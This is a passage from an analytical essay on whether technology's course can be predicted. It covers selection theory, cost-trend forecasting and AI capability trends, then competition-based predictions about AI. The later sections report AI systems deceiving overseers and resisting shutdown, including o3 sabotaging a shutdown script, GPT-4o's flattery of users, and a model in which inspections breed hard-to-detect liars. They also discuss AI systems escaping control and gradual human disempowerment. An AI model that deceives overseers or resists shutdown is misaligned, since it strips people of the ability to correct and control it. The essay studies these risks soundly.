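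None of those terms limits what either country may build. The closest precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It made an accidental war less likely, but the two countries' combined arsenals kept growing for more than twenty years. Shared testing methods could eventually do more than a hotline, because each government would need a way to measure the other's models before it could agree to a limit on them.

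## What selection lets a forecaster predict

The selection argument's sixth premise, that an observer can tell in advance which structures will win, needs separate support. A forecaster has to be able to judge how effective a structure is before seeing whether it wins.

### Measuring fitness before the contest

"The fittest structure wins" can be a claim about the world or a definition. If "fittest" means "whichever wins", the sentence is true of every possible history, including one in which home weavers drove out the factories. Critics have long objected that natural selection is true by definition in this way. The political theorist Samuel Bagg's *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?* (2017) gives the standard answer, which comes partly from the philosopher John Beatty. Fitness is a propensity to survive and multiply, and a variant has it before any contest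 begins, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. If one of two identical bakeries burns down, the two were still equally fit.

This answer keeps the theory from being true by definition. But Bagg adds that the theory is not much use until somebody specifies what raises a variant's fitness in a particular setting. Biologists can often do this by experiment. Lenski's laboratory, for example, mixes evolved bacteria with their ancestor and measures which multiply faster. For looms, the equivalent measure would be the cost of a yard of cloth, which an owner could work out from one trial mill long before the whole trade had changed.

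Even a measure chosen in advance can be the wrong one. An engineer in 1950 who ranked reactor designs by the likely cost of their electricity might well have failed to predict the success of the light-water reactor, which was first adopted because it fitted into a submarine. A forecaster therefore needs to know which quality will decide the competition, and for how long, as well as how the candidates score on it.

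Without such a measure, people can explain almost any outcome after the event. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, accused fellow biologists of doing this. Their title refers to St Mark's in Venice, where the arches under the central dome leave four tapering spaces called spandrels. Any dome set on rounded arches leaves such spaces. The artists filled each one with a mosaic of an evangelist, which fits so well that the space can look as if it was made for the picture. Similarly, the present use of an animal's feature or a firm's rule does not show why it exists.

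Gould and Lewontin's most telling example is an experiment on mountain bluebirds. A researcher named Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the real males were away, once before the females laid their eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males were much more aggressive the first time, both to the dummy and to their mates. Barash explained that a male has most to lose from a rival before there are eggs. Gould and Lewontin replied that the males might simply have recognised the dummy when they saw it again. Barash could have checked by showing other males the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid, but he did not. When another team repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates. Instead of rejecting Barash's explanation, the team suggested that replacement females might be scarcer in their species, so males had to be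 more tolerant.

Both stories are consistent with natural selection, but the opposite results would have been too. David Queller answered Gould and Lewontin's paper with a parody, *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox* (1995), subtitled a critique of a "rhetorical programme". Gould and Lewontin's rhetoric can give the impression that they rejected adaptation, but they agreed with Darwin that selection is the most important cause of evolution, and they demanded tests that an adaptive explanation could fail.

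People who explain history by selection also need to say in advance which traits will be selected. After a war, a historian can credit numbers if mass conscript armies won, or training if small professional armies won. A forecaster has to choose between numbers and training before the war starts.

### Explanations that are true but unhelpful

In his main argument, Bagg grants the determinist that every social practice worth studying is an adaptation, but argues that social scientists would still have little reason to change how they work.

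In the clearest cases, historians already know the explanation without the theory of selection. Irrigation helped the Sumerians outgrow their rivals, and horsemanship helped the Mongols conquer much of Asia. In less clear cases, there are too many possible explanations. Some people may move to the United States for the opportunities capitalism offers, while others may have joined Islamic State because they rejected capitalism. Both explanations are plausible, but they involve opposite pressures, and forecasters cannot use the theory to predict which pressure will matter where. Biologists have an easier task because an animal's main needs, such as food, safety and mates, are few and constant. They can also run controlled experiments, whereas nobody can assign religions at random.

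Bagg thinks firms support his case, even though the market gives them a clear test. Any manager can see why a machine spreads when it makes more goods for less money. But when a firm's success comes from how it organises its work, the theory only gives people a reason to find out what makes efficient firms efficient. Managers and investors are already trying to do that, with a great deal of money at stake.

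Bagg writes about how to explain existing practices and does not directly address forecasts of new ones. But if experts cannot agree on why a firm succeeds when they can visit it and read its accounts, they are unlikely to predict which kind of firm will succeed before anyone has founded one.

Bagg does think selection supports some very broad predictions. For much the same reasons as Dafoe, he sees "something inevitable" about the spread of advanced weapons and hierarchical states, though it was not inevitable that Columbus would be the first European to reach the Americas, or that Europeans would develop the weapons and states for conquest before anyone else. He also concludes that persuading particular groups to give up a harmful practice will not prevent it if it brings an advantage, but changing the conditions that make it advantageous can. The decision of Germany and Japan to do without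 nuclear weapons, under American protection, fits this well.

Even so, the theory gives forecasters a reason for caution. Bagg adopts the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg's idea that every regularity in society is a temporary balance that some new variant will eventually upset. If that is right, anyone who believes in selection should expect social trends to break.

### Telephones and iPhones

Bagg's broad predictions cover kinds of things, such as states and weapons, but not particular cases. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, makes the same distinction in *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, an essay on his blog The Technium. He writes, "Telephones were inevitable, but the iPhone isn't." He thinks electrification was also inevitable, but that societies could choose between alternating and direct current, and between private companies and non-profit suppliers.

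Kelly also separates two meanings of "inevitable". In the weaker sense, an invention only has to exist once. Somebody will eventually build a prototype of almost anything, so nearly every invention qualifies, and a forecaster who predicts only the prototype takes very little risk. In the stronger sense, people have to adopt the invention so widely that its spread no longer depends on individual choices.

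The picture phone shows how much a correct forecast can leave out. An artist drew one in 1878, two years after Bell's patent, and the German post office demonstrated working versions in the 1930s. AT&T showed one at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and then sold the service, but it never had more than about 500 subscribers and the company cancelled it. Forty-five years after the fair, Kelly was making video calls to his daughter in Shanghai. The calls were free, ran on computers and did not involve AT&T. He noted that even then few people made them regularly. Video calls became routine little more than a decade later, after the 2020 pandemic closed offices and schools. People who predicted the picture phone in 1964 were right about the kind of device but wrong about its date, its price, its form and who would profit, so an investor who acted on the forecast would have lost money.

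Kelly admits that separating the inevitable from the optional is useful only if people can do it beforehand. He proposes to check whether a technology advances a dozen long-term trends, including complexity, diversity, efficiency, beauty and sentience. But he gives no way to measure most of these or to weigh one against another, so two people could apply the list to the same technology and disagree. To test the list, he would need to score a set of new technologies now and compare the scores with what happens.

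### What Popper ruled out

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history. His target was what he called historicism, the search for laws or rhythms that govern historical development, and Karl Marx was one of his main examples. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, takes the argument from Popper's own summary. It says that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that scientific methods cannot predict how scientific knowledge will grow, so they cannot predict the future course of history either. Popper concluded that there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicism therefore fails.

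The crucial claim is that future knowledge cannot be predicted. Popper found it convincing in itself, because if knowledge really grows, people cannot know today what they will only learn tomorrow.

He was right about the content of discoveries. Anyone in 1850 who could describe a jet engine in enough detail to show that it would outperform a propeller would already have done much of the inventing. This rules out the strongest version of premise 6, in which an observer identifies the winning structure before anyone has thought of it. Forecasters can still compare designs that exist on paper, as Lilienfeld's transistor did for two decades. They can also predict some failures, since physics gives excellent reason to think nobody will build an engine that runs for ever without fuel.

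The step from unpredictable knowledge to unpredictable history is much weaker. An insurer who has no idea which houses will burn down next year can still estimate how many will. McDonough illustrates Popper's argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not know how farming would improve. But Malthus could have avoided his mistake without foreseeing artificial fertiliser, just by expecting farmers to keep finding ways to grow more food.

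Popper accepted some social predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under stated conditions, but he objected to forecasts from a single unrepeated process. In a passage quoted on the website Farnam Street, he argued that watching one caterpillar, however carefully, will not help anyone predict that it will become a butterfly. This is a serious problem for theories about how civilisation as a whole develops, because, as Kelly concedes, we have seen only one example. It is less of a problem for predictions about individual technologies. Someone who has watched fifty caterpillars can say a good deal about the next one, and we have seen far more than fifty technologies.

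### Forecasting a cost without knowing its causes

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. They treated each as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ (the drift) is its average change per year, and n is a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so if a shortage raises the cost this year, the forecast for every later year starts from that higher cost and does not return to the earlier trend.

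To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and extends it. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, the expected squared error, in units of K², is

[(m − 1)/(m − 3)] × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift, which adds more to the forecast error with each year ahead. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead (τ) as the record goes back (m). Beyond that point, most of the uncertainty is about the rate of progress.

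Farmer and Lafond tested this by going back to each year in the records and forecasting up to 20 years ahead, using only the six years of data up to that point. They made 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were larger, because good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones. After they corrected for this, the model matched the errors well.

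They then forecast the price of solar panels, which had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980. The table applies their corrected formula, with rounded values, to the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt.

| Year | Central forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

The top of the forecast range for 2030 is about 60 times the bottom, but the forecast is still informative because it gives only about a 5 per cent chance that solar panels will cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Prices have since fallen at least as fast as the central forecast. Farmer and Lafond avoided Popper's objection because they did not need to know how manufacturers would reduce prices.

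Farmer and Lafond, however, chose the 53 technologies by looking at the complete records, including years whose data their test forecasts were not supposed to use. They left out 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster in 1960, with a few years of data on solar and nuclear power, would not have known which belonged in the sample. Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results hold when they change which data they include, but the method still works only for technologies that are already improving.

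A steady trend also does not show that progress would continue whatever people did. The simplest forecast, often called a generalised Moore's law, links cost to time. An older rule, Wright's law, links it to total production, because manufacturers learn by making things. If cost is proportional to total production raised to the power −b, and total production grows at a rate g per year, then the logarithm of the cost falls by bg every year, in a straight line, as if time were the cause. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two rules and finds that, in the vast majority of cases, their errors have the same sign and a similar size. But the rules have different implications for what would have happened if governments had not subsidised solar panels. Under Wright's law the price would have fallen much more slowly, so a hard determinist cannot use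 the straight line as evidence that policy made no difference.

### Trends in AI capability

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

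Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. At that rate it would have doubled five times between GPT-4's release and February 2026, reaching just under two hours. It was actually about six times as long. In METR's January 2026 table, the doubling time since 2024 is 89 days.

A second measure shows a similar break. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its paper *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. The trend has been steady since then. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and adding 15 points a year gives 166 for September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167. Extending the earlier rate of about 8 points a year from GPT-4's score of about 126 would have given only about 153.

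The break came at roughly the same time as reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Forecasters could not have predicted that method from the trend up to 2023, and they cannot tell from the present trend what the next important method will be or which company will find it. OpenAI and Anthropic have already alternated in having the model with the longest time horizon.

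Small differences in the assumed rate soon produce large differences in the forecast. Starting from 12 hours, two more years of doubling every seven months would give a horizon of about 130 hours, or three working weeks. Doubling every four months, which is closer to several later estimates, would give about 770 hours, and doubling every 89 days would give about 3,500. The faster trend is less than three years old. If AI progress behaves like the costs that Farmer and Lafond studied, a forecast more than about three years ahead depends mostly on a rate that nobody has been able to measure for long. They also found that faster-improving technologies tend to have larger shocks.

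The measurements also have problems. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. It put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Growth in the horizon could have sped up or slowed down since then without METR being able to tell. Epoch's index currently has no such ceiling, but its points have no natural unit, so a rise of 15 points does not correspond to any particular amount of work that a model can take over.

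### Forecasts that change what they describe

A forecast about technology, unlike a weather forecast, can affect what it predicts, because engineers and investors may act on it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and he expected this to continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the figure to every two years. By the 1990s the chip industry was publishing roadmaps that set out what each kind of supplier had to achieve, and by when, to stay on schedule.

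Making a chip requires lenses, chemicals, machines and design software from many companies. A supplier that was ready two years early would have had nobody to sell to, and one that was two years late would have lost its customers to a rival. Each therefore had good reason to aim for the date it expected the others to meet, and Moore's forecast supplied that date. The regularity of Moore's law is partly evidence of this coordination. If the industry had settled on doubling every three years, progress might have been just as regular.

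Shared belief could not overcome physical limits, however. In the mid-2000s, chips began to overheat, and their clock speeds stopped rising as they had before. Belief had even less effect in nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Costs rose even though utilities built reactors relying on such forecasts.

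*Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities* (Dotson, 2015) extends Winner's point that belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling. Dotson argues that citizens and officials who think technology follows its own course see government's job as helping people adapt to it. In his main example, American officials and companies in the mid-twentieth century used the new word "agribusiness" to present large industrial farms as the next stage of progress. Farm policy moved towards subsidies for corporations, and people who now want smaller farms that use fewer chemicals have to work against decades of that policy.

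In *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism*, a reply to Dotson, Hess (2015) accepts that beliefs matter but objects to explaining so much by them. Large corporations and wealthy donors paid for the think tanks and campaigns that spread the case against regulation, and they would have had money and influence whatever the public thought about technology. The farming example supports Hess, since tractors and combine harvesters gave big farms lower costs as well as a more persuasive public case. Dotson does not estimate how much of the change the belief caused, which would be hard to do without comparing a similar country where people did not hold it.

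Forecasts can also defeat themselves. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx's prediction of revolution as a warning and change how they treated workers to prevent it. Whether a forecast helps or hinders its own fulfilment depends largely on who has the power to act on it and what they want. Unlike Marx's capitalists, chip-makers wanted the prediction about their industry, Moore's law, to hold, and investors in AI companies are in the same position. If they pay for larger computers because they expect capabilities to keep rising, their spending may help sustain the trend, and a loss of confidence could slow it even without a technical obstacle.

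## Predictions about AI drawn from selection

Extending a capability trend gives little idea of how AI systems will behave or what people will use them for. Several writers have tried to predict both by reasoning from competition. They expect that AI systems will evolve selfish traits, that autonomous agents will displace tools that assist people, and that firms and governments will need people less and so serve them less.

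### Selfish machines

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Companies adapt AI systems to different purposes, so the systems vary. Developers build new versions from old ones, or at least reuse their designs and training data, so later systems resemble earlier ones. And people make more copies of the systems they find useful.

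He calls a system "selfish" if it behaves in ways that spread its own kind at the expense of others, whether or not it intends anything. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense.

Hendrycks imagines that careful companies tell their AI agents not to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught. An agent with the looser rule can do everything the other can and other things besides, so it will sometimes earn more. Rivals then have to copy it or lose business. He expects the same pressure to favour agents that deceive their overseers, and agents that become so important to banks, power grids or people's private lives that no one can switch them off. A generation of software can last minutes, so these traits could spread much faster than traits spread in animals.

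Animals often help their relatives, or others that can return the favour. Hendrycks does not expect either motive to protect people, because they are not related to AI systems and would have little to offer a system better than them at everything. He also considers a better outcome, which he thinks is highly improbable, in which one well-meaning laboratory dominates AI as Google has dominated web search. Nearly every advanced system would then reflect that laboratory's intentions, and there would be few competing systems for selection to act on.

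In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They point out that dogs also meet the conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, and the resulting traits depend on that. In AI, companies decide which models to train, release and withdraw, so GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

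A domesticated system is not necessarily safe, since some breeders want fierce dogs and an army could select AI systems for killing. But *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a summary for general readers, adds that even a hostile government would want a weapon that obeys it, because it would gain nothing from one that refused orders and pursued its own aims.

Hendrycks had anticipated part of this reply. He argued that if a company has to choose the most competitive agent to stay in business, its choice is just another form of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich answer that this depends on what the market rewards. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become far safer because passengers care about safety and regulators require it. Pan Am, for example, went bankrupt partly because of the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing.

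Aviation is good evidence that competition does not always make technology more dangerous, but it is a guide to AI only where people can see the failures. Everyone notices when an airliner crashes, whereas an AI system that misleads its overseers may look better to them than an honest one. Whether selection makes AI safer therefore depends largely on how well the people choosing between systems can detect such failures.

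A small model with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a selfish trait earns a system a fraction *g* more copies than its rivals in each generation. Developers detect the trait with probability *d*, and delete the system when they do. The trait spreads only if

(1 + *g*)(1 − *d*) > 1

If the advantage is 5 per cent, developers can stop the trait from spreading by catching one selfish system in twenty. This supports Boudry and Friederich, because a breeder doesn't have to be very observant. But suppose inspectors catch 20 per cent of the systems that lie crudely and only 1 per cent of those that lie subtly. The crude liars then decline by 16 per cent per generation while the subtle ones increase by about 4 per cent, so the developers' inspections breed liars that are hard to detect.

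Boudry and Friederich object that a system that hides its selfishness to pass a test must already be selfish, so the argument is circular. They also see no compelling reason to expect deception to build up over many generations without the designers acting against it. The circularity objection applies to scenarios in which a system plots its own survival, but not to those in which selection favors traits that happen to please the people doing the selecting, since a system can have such traits without plotting.

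OpenAI's GPT-4o had a trait of that kind. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to the model within days because it flattered users excessively, and admitted that it had relied too much on users' short-term feedback. That August it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users who had grown attached to the model protested, and OpenAI quickly restored it for paying customers, but withdrew it again in February 2026. Hendrycks had listed charm and emotional dependence among the traits that would protect an AI system, and they seem to have kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. But the company could still remove the model when it chose to, as Boudry and Friederich would expect.

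Other behaviour looks more alarming but is weaker evidence for Hendrycks's mechanism. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 7 of 100 test runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Competition between rival systems need not have caused this. A model trained to finish tasks may learn to avoid interruptions, because it can't finish a task once it is switched off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that many different goals give a system the same reasons to survive and gain resources. Boudry and Friederich don't address that argument, so their reply to Hendrycks is no reason to worry less about it.

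### When breeders lose control

Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. Animals go feral when they escape and choose their own mates. An AI system would go feral if it copied itself and obtained computing power without human supervision. To evolve, it would also need a source of variation. Most computer viruses copy themselves without changing, so they spread but do not evolve. Both philosophers agree with Hendrycks that a population of highly intelligent feral systems, competing for resources over many generations, would be very dangerous.

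Domestication also comes in degrees. Most house cats live with people but choose their own mates. AI development could reach a similar halfway state if a company kept the formal right to approve each new model but relied on existing models to design, test and recommend it. Boudry and Friederich think that AI systems able to plan their own successors would select them with foresight, so selection would still not be blind. That may be true, but they also argue that a breed's traits depend on what the breeder wants. If AI systems become the breeders, the meekness of dogs is no longer a reason to expect AI to be meek.

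Developers have already lost some control over AI models by publishing their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can copy and modify a published model, and nobody can recall every copy. People still choose which modified versions to run, so selection is not yet undirected, but many people are choosing and they want different things. The OpenAI model that reached the internet in September 2026 was much further from being feral than these models, because the company could stop its training.

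Hendrycks's prediction would be supported if a selfish trait became more common from one generation of models to the next even though developers were trying to remove it. The prediction would be weakened if outside testers, using tests that developers had never seen, found less deception in each generation while competition stayed strong. A single alarming test result isn't evidence either way, because his claim is about how a population changes.

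### Agents and tools

Firms can use AI as a tool that helps an employee, or as an agent that does the work itself. Managers, customers and investors select between these two ways of organising work. In 2016 the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen predicted the result in an essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He was answering people who hoped to make AI safe by restricting it to giving advice, as a navigation program suggests a route and leaves the driving to someone else.

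Branwen gave two reasons why agents would win. First, they are faster. If a person has to approve every step, the process runs at that person's pace, which would be far too slow for a business such as high-frequency share trading. Second, agents are better at thinking as well as acting. Working out an answer involves choosing what to look up, which calculation to run and when to stop. A system that can make these choices itself will learn more and give better advice than one that has to work with whatever it is given.

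Branwen's argument about thinking has held up well. Leading chatbots now search the web, write and run programs, and check the results before they reply. But this has also blurred his distinction between tools and agents, because a chatbot that makes forty searches to answer one question works like an agent even though the person who asked still uses it as a tool.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could instead consist of many separate services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. To design an aircraft, one service might propose a wing, another simulate the airflow and a third look for faults. The collection could be as capable as any single mind, because some services would develop new ones, and nothing in it would need long-term goals of its own.

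Drexler's alternative to one powerful agent is a real one, but it wouldn't necessarily save anyone's job. A thousand narrow services could replace an office's staff as completely as one agent could. Branwen's point about speed also applies. If employees carry the results from one service to the next, they slow everything down, so firms will want software to do the coordinating. That software might stay within narrow limits, or it might gradually take on longer tasks until it was hard to tell from an agent.

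### The last person in the room

Barnett and colleagues argue that firms will eventually use agents to replace virtually all human labour. In their example, a cleaner with a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm can work faster, but every room still needs a person in it. A humanoid robot that cleans by itself removes that limit, because a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They think the same logic applies to nearly every job, so they see tools that assist workers as only a stage on the way to full automation.

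That depends on the last part of the job. Suppose a hotel has 1,000 rooms to clean each day, one person can clean ten a day without help, and machines do their share instantly.

| Share of the work that machines do | Rooms per cleaner | Cleaners needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 |
| 50% | 20 | 50 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 1 |
| 100% | No limit | 0 |

If a hotel has 100 cleaners, automating 99 per cent of their work removes 99 jobs. Automating the last 1 per cent saves only one more wage, and that work may be the hardest part, such as deciding what to do about a guest who has collapsed or a ring left under the bed. Competition will push the hotel to automate it only if a robot that can handle such cases costs less than the remaining cleaner. The hotel may therefore keep one cleaner for a long time.

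Barnett and colleagues have a good answer if the economy grows enormously. With a million hotels instead of one, there might not be enough people to supply even that 1 per cent. Wages for that work would then rise, and so would the reward for automating it. Their case for full automation is much weaker if demand for clean rooms stays the same.

For some years after computers began to beat the best chess players, a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone. Today's programs are so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. Hendrycks expects the same to happen to human contributions elsewhere, and remarks that adding toddlers to a jury of adults would not improve its verdicts. Yet professional chess players still make a living because audiences pay to watch people play, which shows that a machine can outperform people at a task without replacing those whose customers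 want a person to do it.

Radiologists have kept their jobs for other reasons. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because machines would be better at reading scans within five years. By 2025 hundreds of approved programs could help read scans, but American hospitals were still short of radiologists. Reading scans is only part of the job, and someone has to take legal responsibility for the diagnosis.

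The consultancy McKinsey found a similar gap when it surveyed nearly 2,000 managers and employees in the summer of 2025. Of these, 88 per cent said that their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. Only 23 per cent said that they were extending the use of agents beyond trials, and no more than 10 per cent were doing so in any single function, such as marketing or IT. The respondents were reporting on their own employers, and agents have improved a great deal since then, so the figures are a baseline for measuring change rather than a description of late 2026.

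Businesses that build AI into their own software already tend to delegate tasks to it. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that delegation made up 77 per cent of such use of its Claude models, compared with about half of the conversations in its chat application. This supports Branwen, because businesses often remove people from each step when they can. But the figure measures the delegation of tasks, and a company may delegate thousands of them and still employ everyone it did before.

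Adoption does not prove an advantage either. In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on only some of them. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use the tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. Better models may well have reversed the result since, but the mistaken belief still matters because firms copy what seems to work.

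The evidence so far therefore supports the claim that agents are becoming more competitive at many tasks. It does not settle whether they will replace nearly all labour, which Barnett and colleagues expect only "in the long-run". They could make this prediction testable by naming a trade and a date. It would fail in that trade if fully automated firms undersold their rivals for ten years, yet firms that still employed people kept most of the market without legal protection.

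### Firms and states that need people less

Agents could obey their owners perfectly and still leave most people worse off. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without a sudden takeover or a conspiracy by machines. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present. Kulveit and his co-authors think this is more because these institutions cannot function without people than because people vote, choose what to buy and go on strike, which is the usual and more visible explanation.

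In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. Employers pay people because they need their work, and people influence what the economy produces by spending their wages. If AI does the work instead, workers lose those wages, and firms have less reason to make what workers want.

Competition drives the change. A firm that checks every decision its AI makes will be slower than one that does not. Employing people also brings payroll taxes and safety rules that do not apply to software. Even the expectation of automation hastens the change, because students and employers stop investing in skills they think machines will soon have, which makes people less competitive.

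States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that needed educated workers and large, willing armies had reasons to build schools and extend the vote. The paper compares a future state that lives on AI profits to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the powerful and needs its citizens' consent less. Automated forces might also obey an order to fire on a crowd, which soldiers can refuse. Selection between states would favour those that relied on people less if AI made them richer and better armed.

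Norway is a counterexample to the comparison with oil states. It has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, so a state's institutions at the time of a windfall seem to matter. But Norway's government still depends on its people to staff hospitals, run businesses and defend the country. Kulveit and his co-authors predict what happens when a government no longer needs its people for this work either, a situation no country has yet been in.

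They also apply the argument to culture. In the past, a belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such a belief going without human believers.

People might grow richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks, or, in a more severe outcome, AI systems might outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. The decline could be hard to see coming. In a simple model in the paper, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first, as automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, and then collapse before machines can do everything. Good wages today are therefore compatible with the prediction being either right or wrong. To measure progress towards disempowerment more directly, the paper proposes tracking how many major company decisions AI systems make and how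 much money they spend unsupervised.

### Would people let it happen?

Tom Davidson, who researches the risks of advanced AI, published a sceptical reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He praised the point about culture but thought the argument was convincing only if AI systems disobey their owners or a small group of people takes most of the power. Otherwise, in his view, people could have AI systems invest their money for them and could tax the profits of AI companies. Leaders who saw they were losing influence could change the AI systems' goals.

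Kulveit answered in a comment on the reply, *Also very rough response*, that investments and taxes both depend on the state, so people would need the state's protection more than ever. Davidson asked why, since property already depends on the state. Another participant replied that someone who loses their savings but can still work will not starve, while a pensioner who loses their pension might. This is a good answer because wages give people something to fall back on when a government treats them badly, and full automation would remove it.

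But pensioners also provide some evidence for Davidson's view. Most do no paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. Formal power can therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while most other voters are still working.

Kulveit doubts that formal power will last, and gives the British monarchy as an example. British tax officials collect revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend it. One commenter objected that kings did not lose their power gradually, which would make the example fit a violent takeover better than a quiet decline. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649 after a civil war, and James II lost his throne in 1688. Later monarchs gave up power knowing what had happened to those who resisted.

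People could also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls the scenario technologically deterministic because it includes the feedbacks that would worsen disempowerment but leaves out those that would slow it. He expects serious conflict, perhaps between a political bloc of people whose incomes depend on AI companies and another of people who have lost work or independence. He also expects different results in Europe, China and the United States because their laws and institutions differ.

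His historical examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. Jedlička says the direct effects of such protests were often short-lived. But Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians he cites, thought the Swing rioters had been quite successful, because threshing machines did not return on their old scale. More recently, a 2023 strike by American screenwriters won limits on how studios could use AI.

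These cases weaken the claim that people would do nothing. But a strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and his co-authors expect that need to disappear. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed before machines can do the strikers' work, which is also when the danger is easiest to ignore.

Kulveit replies to a related objection in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. People who worry about the economy often rely on the state to correct it, and people who worry about the state rely on culture or on economic power. He compares this to a shell game because each answer moves the problem to another institution, when the same loss of dependence on people weakens them all at once. He is right that the weakening has a shared cause, but the institutions may weaken at different speeds. A government that still depends on voters could act while only part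 of the economy was automated, so the prediction depends on when each institution weakens as well as whether it does.

Nothing that happened in 2025 or 2026 settles whether the prediction is correct. Governments' reluctance to slow AI down suggests that they feel the competitive pressure, but none has yet replaced its taxpayers or its army with AI. The strongest evidence against the prediction would be a country that lived mainly on income from AI for a generation while its citizens kept their political power.

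### Inevitable automation with an open outcome

Someone can accept that full automation is coming and still deny that competition decides who benefits. On this view, technology advances because people need to produce more with less, whatever any one person wants, but people can decide how fast to use it, where, and for whom. If automation makes workers poor, that is because a few people own the machines.

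Alaska shows that a society can share income that few people worked for. The state saves part of its oil revenue in a public fund and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. But in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help close a budget gap. A dividend from AI would depend on politics in the same way. If Kulveit and his co-authors are right, people would need to secure their share of ownership while they still had the power to demand it.

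*Water Above the Ocean* is a reply to Barnett and colleagues by a self-described technodeterminist, who believes that the way a society produces things largely predicts what kind of society it is. Rice farmers, for example, need shared irrigation and have to agree on when to drain their fields, while a single family can manage a wheat farm. This determinism leads to the essay's main worry about AI, which is that if governments no longer need their citizens' work, those citizens will have to rely on the kindness of their rulers.

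Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that runs down to a valley whatever barriers people build. The essay replies that much of the world's water has not reached the lowest point it could, and some has been frozen in glaciers for over a million years. Similarly, the Amish have long declined much of modern technology. But their survival is weak evidence about whole countries, because they live inside a powerful state that defends them. The essay accepts that in a feudal age, stronger neighbours would have conquered less efficient societies.

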